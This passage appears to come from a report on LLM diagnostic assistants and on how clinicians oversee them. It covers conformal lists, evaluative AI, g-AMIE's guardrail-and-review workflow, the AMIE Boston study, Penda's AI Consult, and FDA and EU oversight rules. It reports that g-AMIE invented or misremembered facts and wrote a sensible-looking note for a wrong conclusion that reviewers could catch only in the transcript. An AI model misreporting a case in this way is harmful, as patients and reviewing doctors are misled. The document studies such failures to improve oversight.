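A list can also come with a stated chance that it contains the right diagnosis. The model's own confidence is a poor guide to that chance, since LLMs that report a confidence score are often overconfident, as *ConfAgents* (2025) notes. Conformal prediction instead uses past cases to work out how long the list has to be. For a 90 percent chance of including the right diagnosis, a developer with 99 past cases would proceed as follows:

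1. For each case, the model assigns a probability to every candidate condition. The score is 1 minus the probability it gave to the diagnosis that doctors later confirmed. A high score means the model thought the right answer unlikely.
2. The developer sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.92.
3. For a new patient, the assistant lists every condition with a score of 0.92 or less, which means every condition with a probability of at least 8 percent.

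The developer uses the 90th score because the new patient brings the number of cases to 100. If this patient comes from the same population as the other 99, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. In 90 of those places, it falls at or below the 90th of the earlier scores, so the list includes the right diagnosis. With the 89th score, the list would include it only 89 percent of the time. In general, for n past cases and an accepted miss rate α, the developer uses the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

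Suppose the model gives the 48-year-old a 20 percent probability of a clot, 18 of muscle strain, 14 of pneumonia, 12 of a panic attack and 9 of a heart attack, with everything else below 8. The resulting list has the same five conditions as the bare list. For the 25-year-old, whose probability of muscle strain might be 80 percent, the list has one item. The length of the list is therefore a rough sign of uncertainty.

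### What the 90 percent guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over patients. In a group of 1,000 patients, 100 might have a clot. If the lists contain the right diagnosis for 45 of those 100 and for 855 of the other 900, the overall rate is 90 percent, but 55 of the 100 patients with a clot would receive a list that omits it.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested three models on multiple-choice medical questions, with a target that their lists of answers contain the right one 90 percent of the time. On diagnosis questions, the lists contained the right answer 85.2 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 70B, 89.7 percent for OpenBioLLM 70B and 95.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1 70B. Chance may explain part of the difference. The right answer was always among the options, whereas a real patient may have a disease that isn't among the candidates.

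The guarantee also requires new patients to resemble the past ones, a condition that statisticians call exchangeability. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) lists this condition as the basis of the guarantee. If a hospital moved the imagined system, unchanged, to an emergency department where 400 of every 1,000 patients had a clot, the lists would contain the right diagnosis for 180 of those 400 and 570 of the other 600, and the overall rate would fall to 75 percent.

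Even without such a change, 99 cases are few. The 90 percent is an average over the different sets of 99 cases that a developer might collect. For any one set, the true rate will usually lie between about 83 and 95 percent. With only nine cases, the average is the same, but an unlucky set could give a true rate below 70 percent. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on calibration sets that are too small.

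Conformal prediction adds an estimate of how often such lists miss the right diagnosis, which may reduce the illusion that they are complete. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) cites an experiment in which conformal lists helped people classify images more accurately. But the method doesn't give reasons or suggest a next step, and it counts a missed muscle strain and a missed aortic dissection as equal errors.

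When an assistant's list is calibrated on past cases to include the right diagnosis at a target rate, the main drawback is the time doctors spend reading it. With 99 cases and a 99 percent target, the cut-off is the lowest probability the model gave the right diagnosis in any of those cases. If that was 0.5 percent, the list would include every condition the model rates at 0.5 percent or higher. That might include aortic dissection, but also many conditions that no doctor would consider. A developer could limit this by having the assistant ask a question or defer whenever the list becomes too long.

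### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes leaving out the recommendation. He argues that people who receive one tend to ignore it or fixate on it, and that adding an explanation does little to help because many people don't engage with it. His alternative, evaluative AI, narrows the options to a few plausible ones and gives the evidence for and against each. The user chooses which to explore and makes the decision.

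Miller gives the example of a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses, of which the software highlights three. For one of them, a common skin cancer called basal cell carcinoma, it lists the location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for, and the asymmetric shape, itching and recent colour change as evidence against. Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who did best quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it.

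For the 48-year-old, the format might look like this, in alphabetical order:

| Possible diagnosis | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Aortic dissection | Sudden start | Rare; pain is on the right and worse with a deep breath |
| Collapsed lung | Sudden pain on one side, breathlessness | Nothing in the description |
| Heart attack | Sudden chest pain, breathlessness | Pain is sharp, on the right and worse with a deep breath |
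| Muscle strain | Lifted a suitcase; pain is worse with a deep breath | Does not explain the breathlessness |
| Panic attack | Sudden start, breathlessness | Pain is on one side and changes with breathing |
| Pneumonia | Pain on breathing in, breathlessness | No fever or cough; sudden start |
| Pulmonary embolism | Sudden start, pain on breathing in, breathlessness, long flight | No leg swelling or earlier clot |

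This links the findings to each condition. It also shows that the bare list omitted a collapsed lung, even though nothing in the description counts against one. Aortic dissection appears only because the selection took into account danger as well as probability.

The table doesn't show how much each finding matters. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, measure this with the "weight of evidence", which is

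log [P(finding if the disease is present) / P(finding if it is absent)].

A positive weight supports the disease and a negative weight counts against it. The D-dimer test from the earlier example is positive in 95 percent of patients with a clot and 50 percent of those without, so a positive result has a weight of log(0.95/0.50), or 0.64. A negative result has a weight of log(0.05/0.50), or −2.3, so it counts against a clot more than three times as strongly as a positive result counts for one. A table with two entries of equal size would not show this difference.

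Software can add up the weights of several findings, but the simple version assumes that the findings are independent within each group. Pain on breathing in and breathlessness often have the same cause, so adding both would count some of the evidence twice. Le and colleagues also let the user adjust how much a finding counts. In their example, a clinician ignores dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion, although the model gives it a high weight.

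### Tests of evaluative AI

The two main experiments disagree, and neither involved clinicians. Le and colleagues asked members of the public to judge whether house prices were low, medium or high. People who saw the evidence for all three options judged more accurately than those who got a recommendation with supporting evidence. They also followed wrong advice less often, but were slightly more likely to reject good advice.

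Kornowicz had 375 people in Germany estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Some worked alone, and others received a recommendation, evidence or both. The evaluative AI group could click two buttons to see the evidence for and against. Kornowicz measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of the estimates. A perfect score is 0, and answering "50 percent" every time gives 0.25. The evaluative AI group averaged 0.230, people who worked alone 0.200, and those who saw only a recommendation 0.173. These differences could be due to chance, so the study showed neither benefit nor harm from the evaluative format.

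People in the evaluative group took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people who worked alone, and only 57 of the 91 opened the evidence in every round. Miller had warned that his format would require more effort and that people might ignore it. But Kornowicz's AI scored 0.178, not much better than the unaided participants, so even ideal use of its evidence might not have helped much.

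Clinical evidence is scarce. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses, but Kornowicz noted later that year that it had not been tested empirically. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) follows the development of a Norwegian system that predicts the risk of cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of infants. The three clinicians in the study trusted the system once a simple graph let them compare its predictions with their own assessments. The test covered nine infants, and the clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on further treatment, so the study can't show whether the system would have improved their decisions. No controlled trial of evaluative AI seems to have measured clinicians' diagnostic accuracy.

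The closest medical evidence comes from studies of doctors and students who weigh the evidence themselves. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes a method in which a doctor takes one diagnosis at a time and looks for findings that contradict it, including expected symptoms that are absent. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) notes that this had improved accuracy in internal medicine and general practice. However, *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) found no benefit among 186 students. An assistant that supplies the evidence would save time, but it might also spare doctors the thinking that makes reflection useful. When Kornowicz's participants explained their estimates, the unaided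 group mentioned an average of 3.1 personal characteristics, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative group.

Miller's proposal also conflicts with the idea that an assistant should give a leading diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists did better with a chain of thought than with a list, which is some evidence against the proposal. However, the list in that study was ranked and did not include a systematic case against each item.

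Leaving out the leading diagnosis may be worth trying when a doctor has time to think. Miller intends the format for infrequent, fairly serious decisions by people who have time to explore the options. It suits a patient at home much less well because the table gives no probability or next step. The table takes about half a minute to read, about twice as long as specialists spent on each report from the PreA chatbot.

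### Linking the evidence to a decision

Developers can add the next step by giving the output more structure. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) proposes a diagram with findings at the bottom, diagnoses in the middle and treatments at the top. Lines show which findings support or count against each diagnosis, and which diagnoses support or count against each treatment. Users can add findings or change their weights. If a doctor pressed on the 48-year-old's chest and reproduced the pain, they could enter that finding and see how it affected the case for muscle strain and the case for an anticoagulant.

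*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes Decision2Care, a system that chooses from a fixed set of actions. At each stage, it records the evidence available and the probability it assigned to each option. A clinician can use this record to decide whether to approve, change or reject a proposed order. If the system misses a diagnosis, reviewers can go through the record step by step, as hospitals do in meetings about deaths and complications.

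The recorded probabilities help only if they are accurate, and the recorded evidence may not be what the decision was based on. The paper suggests testing this by removing results from the patient's chart. Its evaluation has so far used only past cases and has not measured how long clinicians need to review each case or whether patients benefit.

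## Workflows that place a clinician before the decision

A system such as Decision2Care proposes an order, which a clinician approves or rejects at the end of the process. Other designs involve the clinician after the assistant has questioned the patient, during the conversation, or only when software detects a likely mistake. This choice determines who sees a wrong diagnosis first and how much of the clinician's time the assistant saves, if any.

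### How g-AMIE separates questions from advice

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for interviewing patients by text chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), which runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash. It may ask questions but may not give individual advice, meaning a diagnosis of the patient's own case or a recommendation tailored to it, such as a test, a drug or a referral. A doctor supplies that advice later. The researchers call this asynchronous oversight because the doctor doesn't have to be present during the chat.

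For the 48-year-old with chest pain, the process would work like this:

1. g-AMIE asks about the symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Before each reply, it updates a summary of the case and decides whether it knows enough to form a first differential.
2. It then asks questions that could separate the candidate diagnoses, such as whether a leg is swollen or whether the patient has had a fever. The patient does not see the differential.
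3. It reads a summary back to the patient, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a doctor will review the conversation.
4. It writes a case note and drafts a message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and next steps.
5. A doctor reads the note, edits it where necessary, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

A separate "guardrail" agent checks each reply for individual advice before the patient sees it and can have it rewritten up to three times. When a patient actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

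g-AMIE's case note follows SOAP, a format that doctors already use. The subjective section records what the patient reports, and the objective section records measurements and test results. The assessment contains the differential and the reasons for it, and the plan contains the next steps. The software enforces this structure, so g-AMIE can't list conditions without also giving its reasoning and a plan. The doctor reviews the note in a "clinician cockpit", a screen that also shows the full transcript and the draft message, so they can check the note's claims against what the patient typed.

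The rule against individual advice also blocks good advice. Taken literally, it would prevent g-AMIE from telling the 48-year-old to go to an emergency department, even though the doctor might not open the case for hours. A real service would need an exception for emergencies, or a doctor who reviews urgent cases within minutes.

Some services already involve clinicians in other ways. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. This is quicker for the patient, but a doctor has to be available whenever someone is chatting.

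### The simulated trial

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases. Patient actors played each case three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE and once with a clinician from each of two comparison groups. The groups were 20 primary care doctors with a median of 4.5 years of experience, and 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants, who often work under a doctor's supervision. All the clinicians followed the same rule against individual advice and wrote their own notes and draft messages.

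Twenty more experienced doctors then reviewed the cases without being told who had conducted the interview. Finally, 19 independent doctors graded the conversations and the notes, before and after editing.

| | g-AMIE | Primary care doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
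| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The graders found possible advice in six of g-AMIE's 60 conversations but considered none of it definite. In one, g-AMIE suggested keeping a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. It is hard to decide what counts as advice, and only one person judged each conversation. Three raters who had earlier labelled 1,309 chatbot replies for advice agreed about 80 percent of the time.

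The table does not show that g-AMIE is better than ordinary clinicians. Doctors usually talk to patients, examine them and discuss possible diagnoses as they go. In the trial, they had to type, withhold their opinions and write a note for someone else, without special training. Vedadi and colleagues say the trial probably underestimates clinicians. They also chose the cases partly based on earlier results from doctors and AMIE, and an AI grader produced the diagnostic accuracy figures. The trial is more convincing evidence that a model can take a thorough history without announcing a diagnosis, which is mainly what it was designed to test.

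### What the reviewing doctors changed

The review step was meant to make g-AMIE's output safer, but it did not reliably improve the diagnoses. Edits improved g-AMIE's differential in only 4 of the 60 cases (6.7 percent) and made it worse in 13. Edits improved the differentials of the two clinician groups more often, in 20.0 and 16.7 percent of cases.

Part of this difference may be statistical, because g-AMIE's drafts started with higher grades, and a draft with the top grade can only stay the same or get worse. Reviewers and graders may also have wanted different things from a note. But the graders judged that reviewers had failed to edit g-AMIE's message to the patient appropriately in 43.3 percent of cases, so disagreement about the differential is not the only problem.

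The reviewers added missing urgent referrals and consistently corrected invented or misremembered facts, which affected 12.5 percent of g-AMIE's output, about the same as the clinicians'. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and used its supposed absence as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. The error was visible only in the transcript, so a reviewer who read only the note would have seen a sensible argument.

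Reviewers also shortened g-AMIE's notes, which were much longer than the clinicians', often by deleting the reasons for the differential. This could turn a reasoned conclusion back into a list. The next doctor to open the record might need those reasons, even if the reviewing doctor may not. A better design could put them in a collapsible section, so that the note is short to read but keeps its reasoning.

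### How much time the review takes

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40 percent less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text in an earlier AMIE study. Reviewers rejected the message in 6.7 percent of cases. If each of those patients also needed a full consultation, the saving would fall to about a third.

The time saved in a real clinic is uncertain, because the comparison comes from two separate studies and people generally talk faster than they type. In interviews, seven reviewers also described the work as demanding. They wanted to contact the patient directly, for example to ask one missing question, but the cockpit only let them send the message or request a full follow-up.

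Doctors in a busy clinic would probably also be under pressure to review faster. A doctor could approve a g-AMIE message as quickly as the specialists in China read PreA's reports, but would hardly have time to compare the note with the transcript.

### AMIE with real patients in Boston

Google later tried a newer version of AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025 (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations, then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

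The patients were adults who had booked an urgent appointment for a single complaint. Clinic staff had already determined that they did not need emergency care, so the 48-year-old with sudden chest pain would probably not have qualified. The study also excluded patients who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, lacked a computer, or did not speak English as their first language.

Each patient chatted with AMIE from home up to five days before the appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version ended the chat by presenting possible diagnoses, which it described as topics to discuss with the clinician. The patient saw these diagnoses before the treating clinician did. AMIE also drew up a management plan, but the researchers kept it for later grading and showed it to neither the patient nor the clinician.

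A supervising physician watched every conversation live over a video call with screen sharing. The supervisor could stop it if the patient seemed likely to harm themselves or someone else, became very distressed, might be clinically harmed by the conversation, or asked to stop. Afterwards, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The treating clinician, who was always a different person, received the transcript and a summary.

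No supervisor had to stop a conversation, but with 100 completed conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3 percent, and it could be higher among the patients the study excluded. According to the preprint, supervisors made remarks to patients three times, once to check symptoms that could have indicated an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still in the future. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one hallucination and five clinical clarifications from the version in *The Lancet*, so the journal version seems to count these interventions more broadly.

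### Why the reported results differ

The preprint appeared in March 2026 and the *Lancet* version on October 8. According to the preprint's summary, AMIE's differential included the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases, while Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports a match in "more than half". The two figures are different measures of the same patients.

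| Position of the final diagnosis | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First in AMIE's list | 55 of 98 | 56% |
| Among the first three | 73 of 98 | 75% |
| Among the first seven | 88 of 98 | 90% |

"More than half" almost certainly refers to the first row, and Libnanews' *AMIE* gives the same three percentages for the published study. The patient counts differ because 114 people started the study, 100 finished the chat and 98 also attended their appointments. Of the other two, one had recovered and one was outside Massachusetts, and state law did not allow the telehealth visit.

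AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases and ranked it first in 55 of those 88, or 62.5 percent. This is close to the two-thirds for o1 on difficult published cases, although the Boston patients had everyday complaints. Patients who believed the first item would have had the wrong explanation in 43 of the 98 cases.

Even the 90 percent figure is less reliable than it appears. A diagnosis counted as correct if it was "very close" to the final one. Two of the researchers, including Adam Rodman, scored AMIE's lists after helping to decide each patient's final diagnosis, though they had not seen AMIE's output when they decided. Rodman was also a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study.

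The final diagnosis was not fully independent of AMIE either. In 52 cases, it was a clinician's judgement unconfirmed by any diagnostic test, and that clinician may have read AMIE's list before seeing the patient. If AMIE suggested a viral infection, the clinician agreed, and the patient recovered, AMIE would count as correct even if the cause had been something else. Hits Radio's phrase "eventual confirmed diagnosis" fits only the 46 cases that a test confirmed, fewer than half of the total. AMIE remained accurate in those cases, although it tended to score somewhat higher in the others.

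### What a study without a comparison group cannot show

Every patient in the Boston study used AMIE, so the study can't show that AMIE made diagnoses more accurate, prevented harm or saved time. It also can't separate AMIE's effect from the supervisor's. For example, patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat, but they had also just spoken to a physician who could correct the chatbot's mistakes.

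The clinicians' opinions have the same limitation. They returned 60 questionnaires about the 98 appointments and had read AMIE's material beforehand in 44 of those cases. They found it helpful in 33 of the 44 and thought it might have changed what they did in 25. The researchers did not establish whether any such changes helped the patients. Some clinicians found the material inefficient because it arrived outside their usual preparation time and they had to review the same patient more than once.

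A clinician rated one chat "somewhat harmful". Libnanews reports that AMIE had named lymphoma as a possibility, which the clinician feared had made the patient anxious. An approval step like g-AMIE's would have let a doctor remove the mention of lymphoma or explain how likely it was before the patient read it. The live supervisor could talk to the patient only after the patient had been shown the possibility.

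The study compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the treating clinicians. Graders found no significant difference in the quality of the differentials or the safety of the plans, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. With 98 patients, the study could have missed a real difference. The researchers also cut the longer differential, usually AMIE's, to the length of the shorter one so that graders could not easily tell which was AMIE's. The grades therefore do not reflect the full lists that patients saw. The clinicians had the advantage of being able to examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's transcript.

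Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study cannot show how safe AMIE would be without such close supervision. That supervision also makes the workflow impractical for everyday use, because it occupies one doctor for the whole chat and another for the appointment. The Boston results give little support for saving doctors' time by having them check only the conversations in which the model is unsure. AMIE's confidence rose during the conversations whether or not its diagnosis was right, and it was not associated with accuracy.

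In *What is a phase 1 AI trial?*, Prasad criticises an uncontrolled AI study in *The Lancet* on similar grounds and calls for randomised trials with outcomes that matter to patients, such as length of hospital stay or death within 30 days. Those outcomes suit hospital patients better than people with a sore throat, so researchers in an urgent care clinic could instead measure missed diagnoses, unplanned emergency visits and unnecessary tests. They could assign some patients to a version of AMIE that only takes a history, and others to one that also shows them a differential, to test whether the list itself helps.

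The Boston study is still useful as a first step, since the earlier evidence on AMIE came from simulations. It shows that most patients who started the conversation could complete it, and it identified practical obstacles, such as screen sharing and slow typing, that actors in a simulation might never encounter.

### A second reader in the background

A clinician can also see the patient first and let software check the work. The largest test of this approach took place at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, describes the tool, AI Consult, which runs on GPT-4o. It checks the record as the clinician fills it in and shows a colour. Green means it has found no problem, yellow marks a concern the clinician may choose to read, and red marks a serious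 concern the clinician must read before continuing. The clinician always makes the final decision.

For example, if a clinician entered "muscle strain" for the 48-year-old, such a tool could flag the sudden breathlessness and the long flight. The clinician would already have formed an opinion, so the software would only need to show what might be wrong with it. This avoids giving the clinician a list for every patient, since most patients do not need one.

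The study compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. These are relative reductions, so if 20 of every 100 visits contained a diagnostic error without the tool, about 17 would still contain one with it. The physicians judged care from the written record, and the tool prompts clinicians to document more, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

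The usefulness of software that reviews visits in the background depends on how often its warnings are right. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 visits contain a serious error, and that the software flags 40 of them along with 5 percent of the 950 visits without one. Clinicians would see about 88 warnings, 48 of them false, and might start to dismiss them. The software would also give a green light to ten visits with serious errors, which a clinician who was already unsure might take as confirmation. Penda's researchers stress that the results required active efforts to get clinicians to use the tool, so installing the same software elsewhere may not produce the same benefit.

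### Whose opinion should come first

AI Consult responds to work a clinician has already done, whereas a doctor who opens a g-AMIE case sees the model's assessment before forming an opinion. So did the Boston clinicians who read AMIE's summary before the appointment. Earlier evidence on which order is better is mixed. Seeing the recommendation first increased deference in the Columbia research, but early suggestions made family doctors more accurate in the studies that Kourtidis and colleagues described.

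Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether the clinician or the model should assess a case first in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians and written cases. Some clinicians saw a customised GPT model's assessment before giving their own, while others gave their own first. In both groups, the model then wrote a synthesis of where the two assessments agreed and disagreed. Average scores were 85 percent when the model went first and 82 percent when the clinician did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians with conventional resources averaged 75 percent, and the model alone scored 90 percent.

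Deferring to a model this accurate usually helps, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a doctor is right in 75 of 100 cases and the model in 90. Both are right in 70, only the model in 20, only the doctor in five, and neither in five. If the doctor sides with the model in 60 percent of the cases where only one of them is right, the final answer is correct in 84 cases (70 + 12 + 2). If seeing the model's answer first raises that share to 80 percent, the total is 87 (70 + 16 + 1). By deferring more often, the doctor corrects four more of their own errors and introduces one new one.

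Deferring to the model helps less when the model is weaker. If the doctor alone and the model alone were each right in 15 cases, more deference to the model would not improve accuracy on average and would only change which patients were misdiagnosed. An order that works well for common complaints may work badly for rare diseases or for patients unlike those in the model's training data. The average scores in the trial by Everett and colleagues do not show how each order performs when the model is wrong.

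In Barish and colleagues' guide for hospital doctors, the clinician thinks the case through before consulting the LLM. This improves the prompt, since a doctor who has noticed a patient's recent flight, for example, will include it. But it takes time, and a doctor who is already sure of a wrong first diagnosis may hold on to it.

Recording the clinician's diagnosis first also lets a hospital measure how the model changes diagnoses. If a doctor writes "pulmonary embolism", reads the model's list and wrongly switches to "muscle strain", the record shows that the advice may have caused the error. A hospital that shows the list first lacks this evidence, as did the radiologists' trial.

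A system like g-AMIE could collect this information without slowing down every review. In a random tenth of cases, the cockpit could hide the assessment and plan until the doctor had read the transcript and entered a leading diagnosis. A service handling 1,000 cases a week would then have 100 records each week of the doctor's opinion before and after seeing the model's.

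## When a human check catches errors, and what the law asks of it

A doctor who reviews an assistant's output protects the patient only if the doctor notices the errors and corrects them. Hospitals and companies that promise a "human in the loop" tend to take this for granted, but it depends on four premises:

1. The reviewer sees the patient's case and the basis of the output.
2. The reviewer judges the case independently of the model.
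3. The reviewer and the model make their errors on different cases.
4. The reviewer has the time and the authority to act.

When these premises fail, reviewers miss more errors. Suppose a model errs in 10 percent of cases. If reviewers miss 30 percent of those errors, 3 percent of patients still receive a wrong diagnosis, and if they miss 80 percent, 8 percent of patients do. A hospital could truthfully claim at either rate that a doctor checks every case.

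The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that reviewers replace every error they catch with the right diagnosis and never change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study did neither reliably.

### The US exemption for software a doctor can check

US law turns the first premise into a legal test. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software for clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, so a developer whose product qualifies avoids that regulation. The product has to meet four criteria:

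- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. Software that gives recommendations to patients does not qualify, however well it explains them.

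To help software meet the requirement for independent review, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, how they built and tested it, and how well it performed. The output should also include the relevant facts about the patient and identify any that are missing. The agency warns against overloading the reader and suggests starting with the information that matters most to the decision.

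One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads a patient's record after a mammogram and lists follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases, and the doctor has plenty of time. The program still fails the test because the doctor cannot tell which facts it took from the record or which most influenced the list. The bare five-item list for the 48-year-old with chest pain would presumably fail for the same reason, since it doesn't mention the flight, the lack of fever or anything else the doctor could check.

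The FDA wants the doctor to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. An LLM can easily produce text that looks like a basis for its recommendation, but if the text doesn't reflect how the LLM reached that recommendation, the doctor can't learn this from it, even if every claim in it is true.

The reviewer also needs to see the case itself. When g-AMIE overlooked a patient's abdominal pain, it wrote a note with a sensible argument for the wrong conclusion, and the mistake was visible only in the transcript. Even a developer that documents its product thoroughly could give the doctor a summary that omits the decisive fact.

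### Lists and single answers in the FDA's guidance

The FDA has changed its position on whether software should give one answer or several. Under the 2022 version of its *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a ranked or unranked list of diagnostic options could qualify for the exemption, but a single specific diagnosis could not. The agency reasoned that automation bias may be more likely when software gives one answer, because the user may accept it without considering other information. It also counted a risk score for a particular disease as a specific answer.

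So in 2022, developers had a legal reason to prefer "five possible conditions" to "probably a clot in the lung", or even to "a 20 percent chance of a clot". The rule is therefore a possible cause of lists without conclusions, alongside prompts, scoring and cautious training, though nobody seems to have shown that it shaped any LLM product. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics said the rule forced developers to offer artificial choices even where guidelines pointed to a single best option.

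The agency revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29.

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| List of options for a clinician | Can qualify for the exemption | Can qualify for the exemption |
| Single recommendation | Does not qualify | Does not qualify, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
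| Risk score for one disease | Does not qualify | The same leniency can apply, for example to long-term heart risk but not to risk in the next 24 hours |
| Urgent decisions | Do not qualify | Do not qualify |

The FDA's leniency towards single recommendations is enforcement discretion, meaning that the software is still legally a device and the agency could later decide to enforce the rules. One of the agency's new examples is a program that gives a clinician a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The program may present several diagnoses, or only one "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable", and the clinician has to review and finalise the result.

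That allowance would not let a program name only a clot for the 48-year-old. A clot is the leading diagnosis at an illustrative 20 percent, but the alternatives together are four times as likely. A reasoned conclusion would fit the rule better than a single diagnosis or a list without a conclusion, because it ranks the clot first, keeps the other dangerous conditions under consideration and gives reasons the doctor can check.

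The 2026 text no longer contains the sentence about single answers and automation bias. The trial by Spitzer and colleagues gives some support for dropping it, because radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list more than twice as often as a wrong single answer. But the trial included so few wrong answers that the opposite claim would be just as hard to defend.

The exemption also leaves out urgent decisions. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency used to count against software under two of the criteria and now counts only under the one about independent review. The practical result is much the same, because the agency believes a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. For example, it lists as a device a program that uses heart-tracing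 reports and blood results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. An assistant meant to help emergency doctors decide about the 48-year-old would probably be a device too.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

In the US, a clinician's ability to review the software can exempt it from device regulation, while the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

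Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision, as a diagnostic assistant for doctors does.

Being aware of automation bias is a weak defence against it, however. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered the limits of LLMs, but they still did worse with flawed advice than with good advice. A hospital that trains its doctors about automation bias and records their attendance may still not know how many errors they miss.

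These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The first date is for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, and the second is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices. A hospital that buys a diagnostic assistant this year may therefore use it for well over a year before Article 14 applies.

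Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (October 2026) complain in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that official bodies regularly ask for human oversight of clinical AI but seldom explain when a person should step in or how a hospital could check that the oversight works. This complaint applies to both legal systems, because a product can qualify for the US exemption, and a developer can design the controls that Article 14 describes, without anyone measuring what share of wrong diagnoses the reviewers catch.

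### Independence runs both ways

Trials of automation bias measure how much a model influences a doctor. Doctors also influence the model, because they often tell it what they think before asking for its opinion. A doctor who types "probably a pulled muscle, anything else?" about the 48-year-old may get an answer that favours that diagnosis.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (March 2026) measured this effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They tested eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, counting each level of reasoning effort separately, for a total of 21 model settings. Each model first diagnosed a case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's differential and suggested next steps, along with an instruction to do its own analysis.

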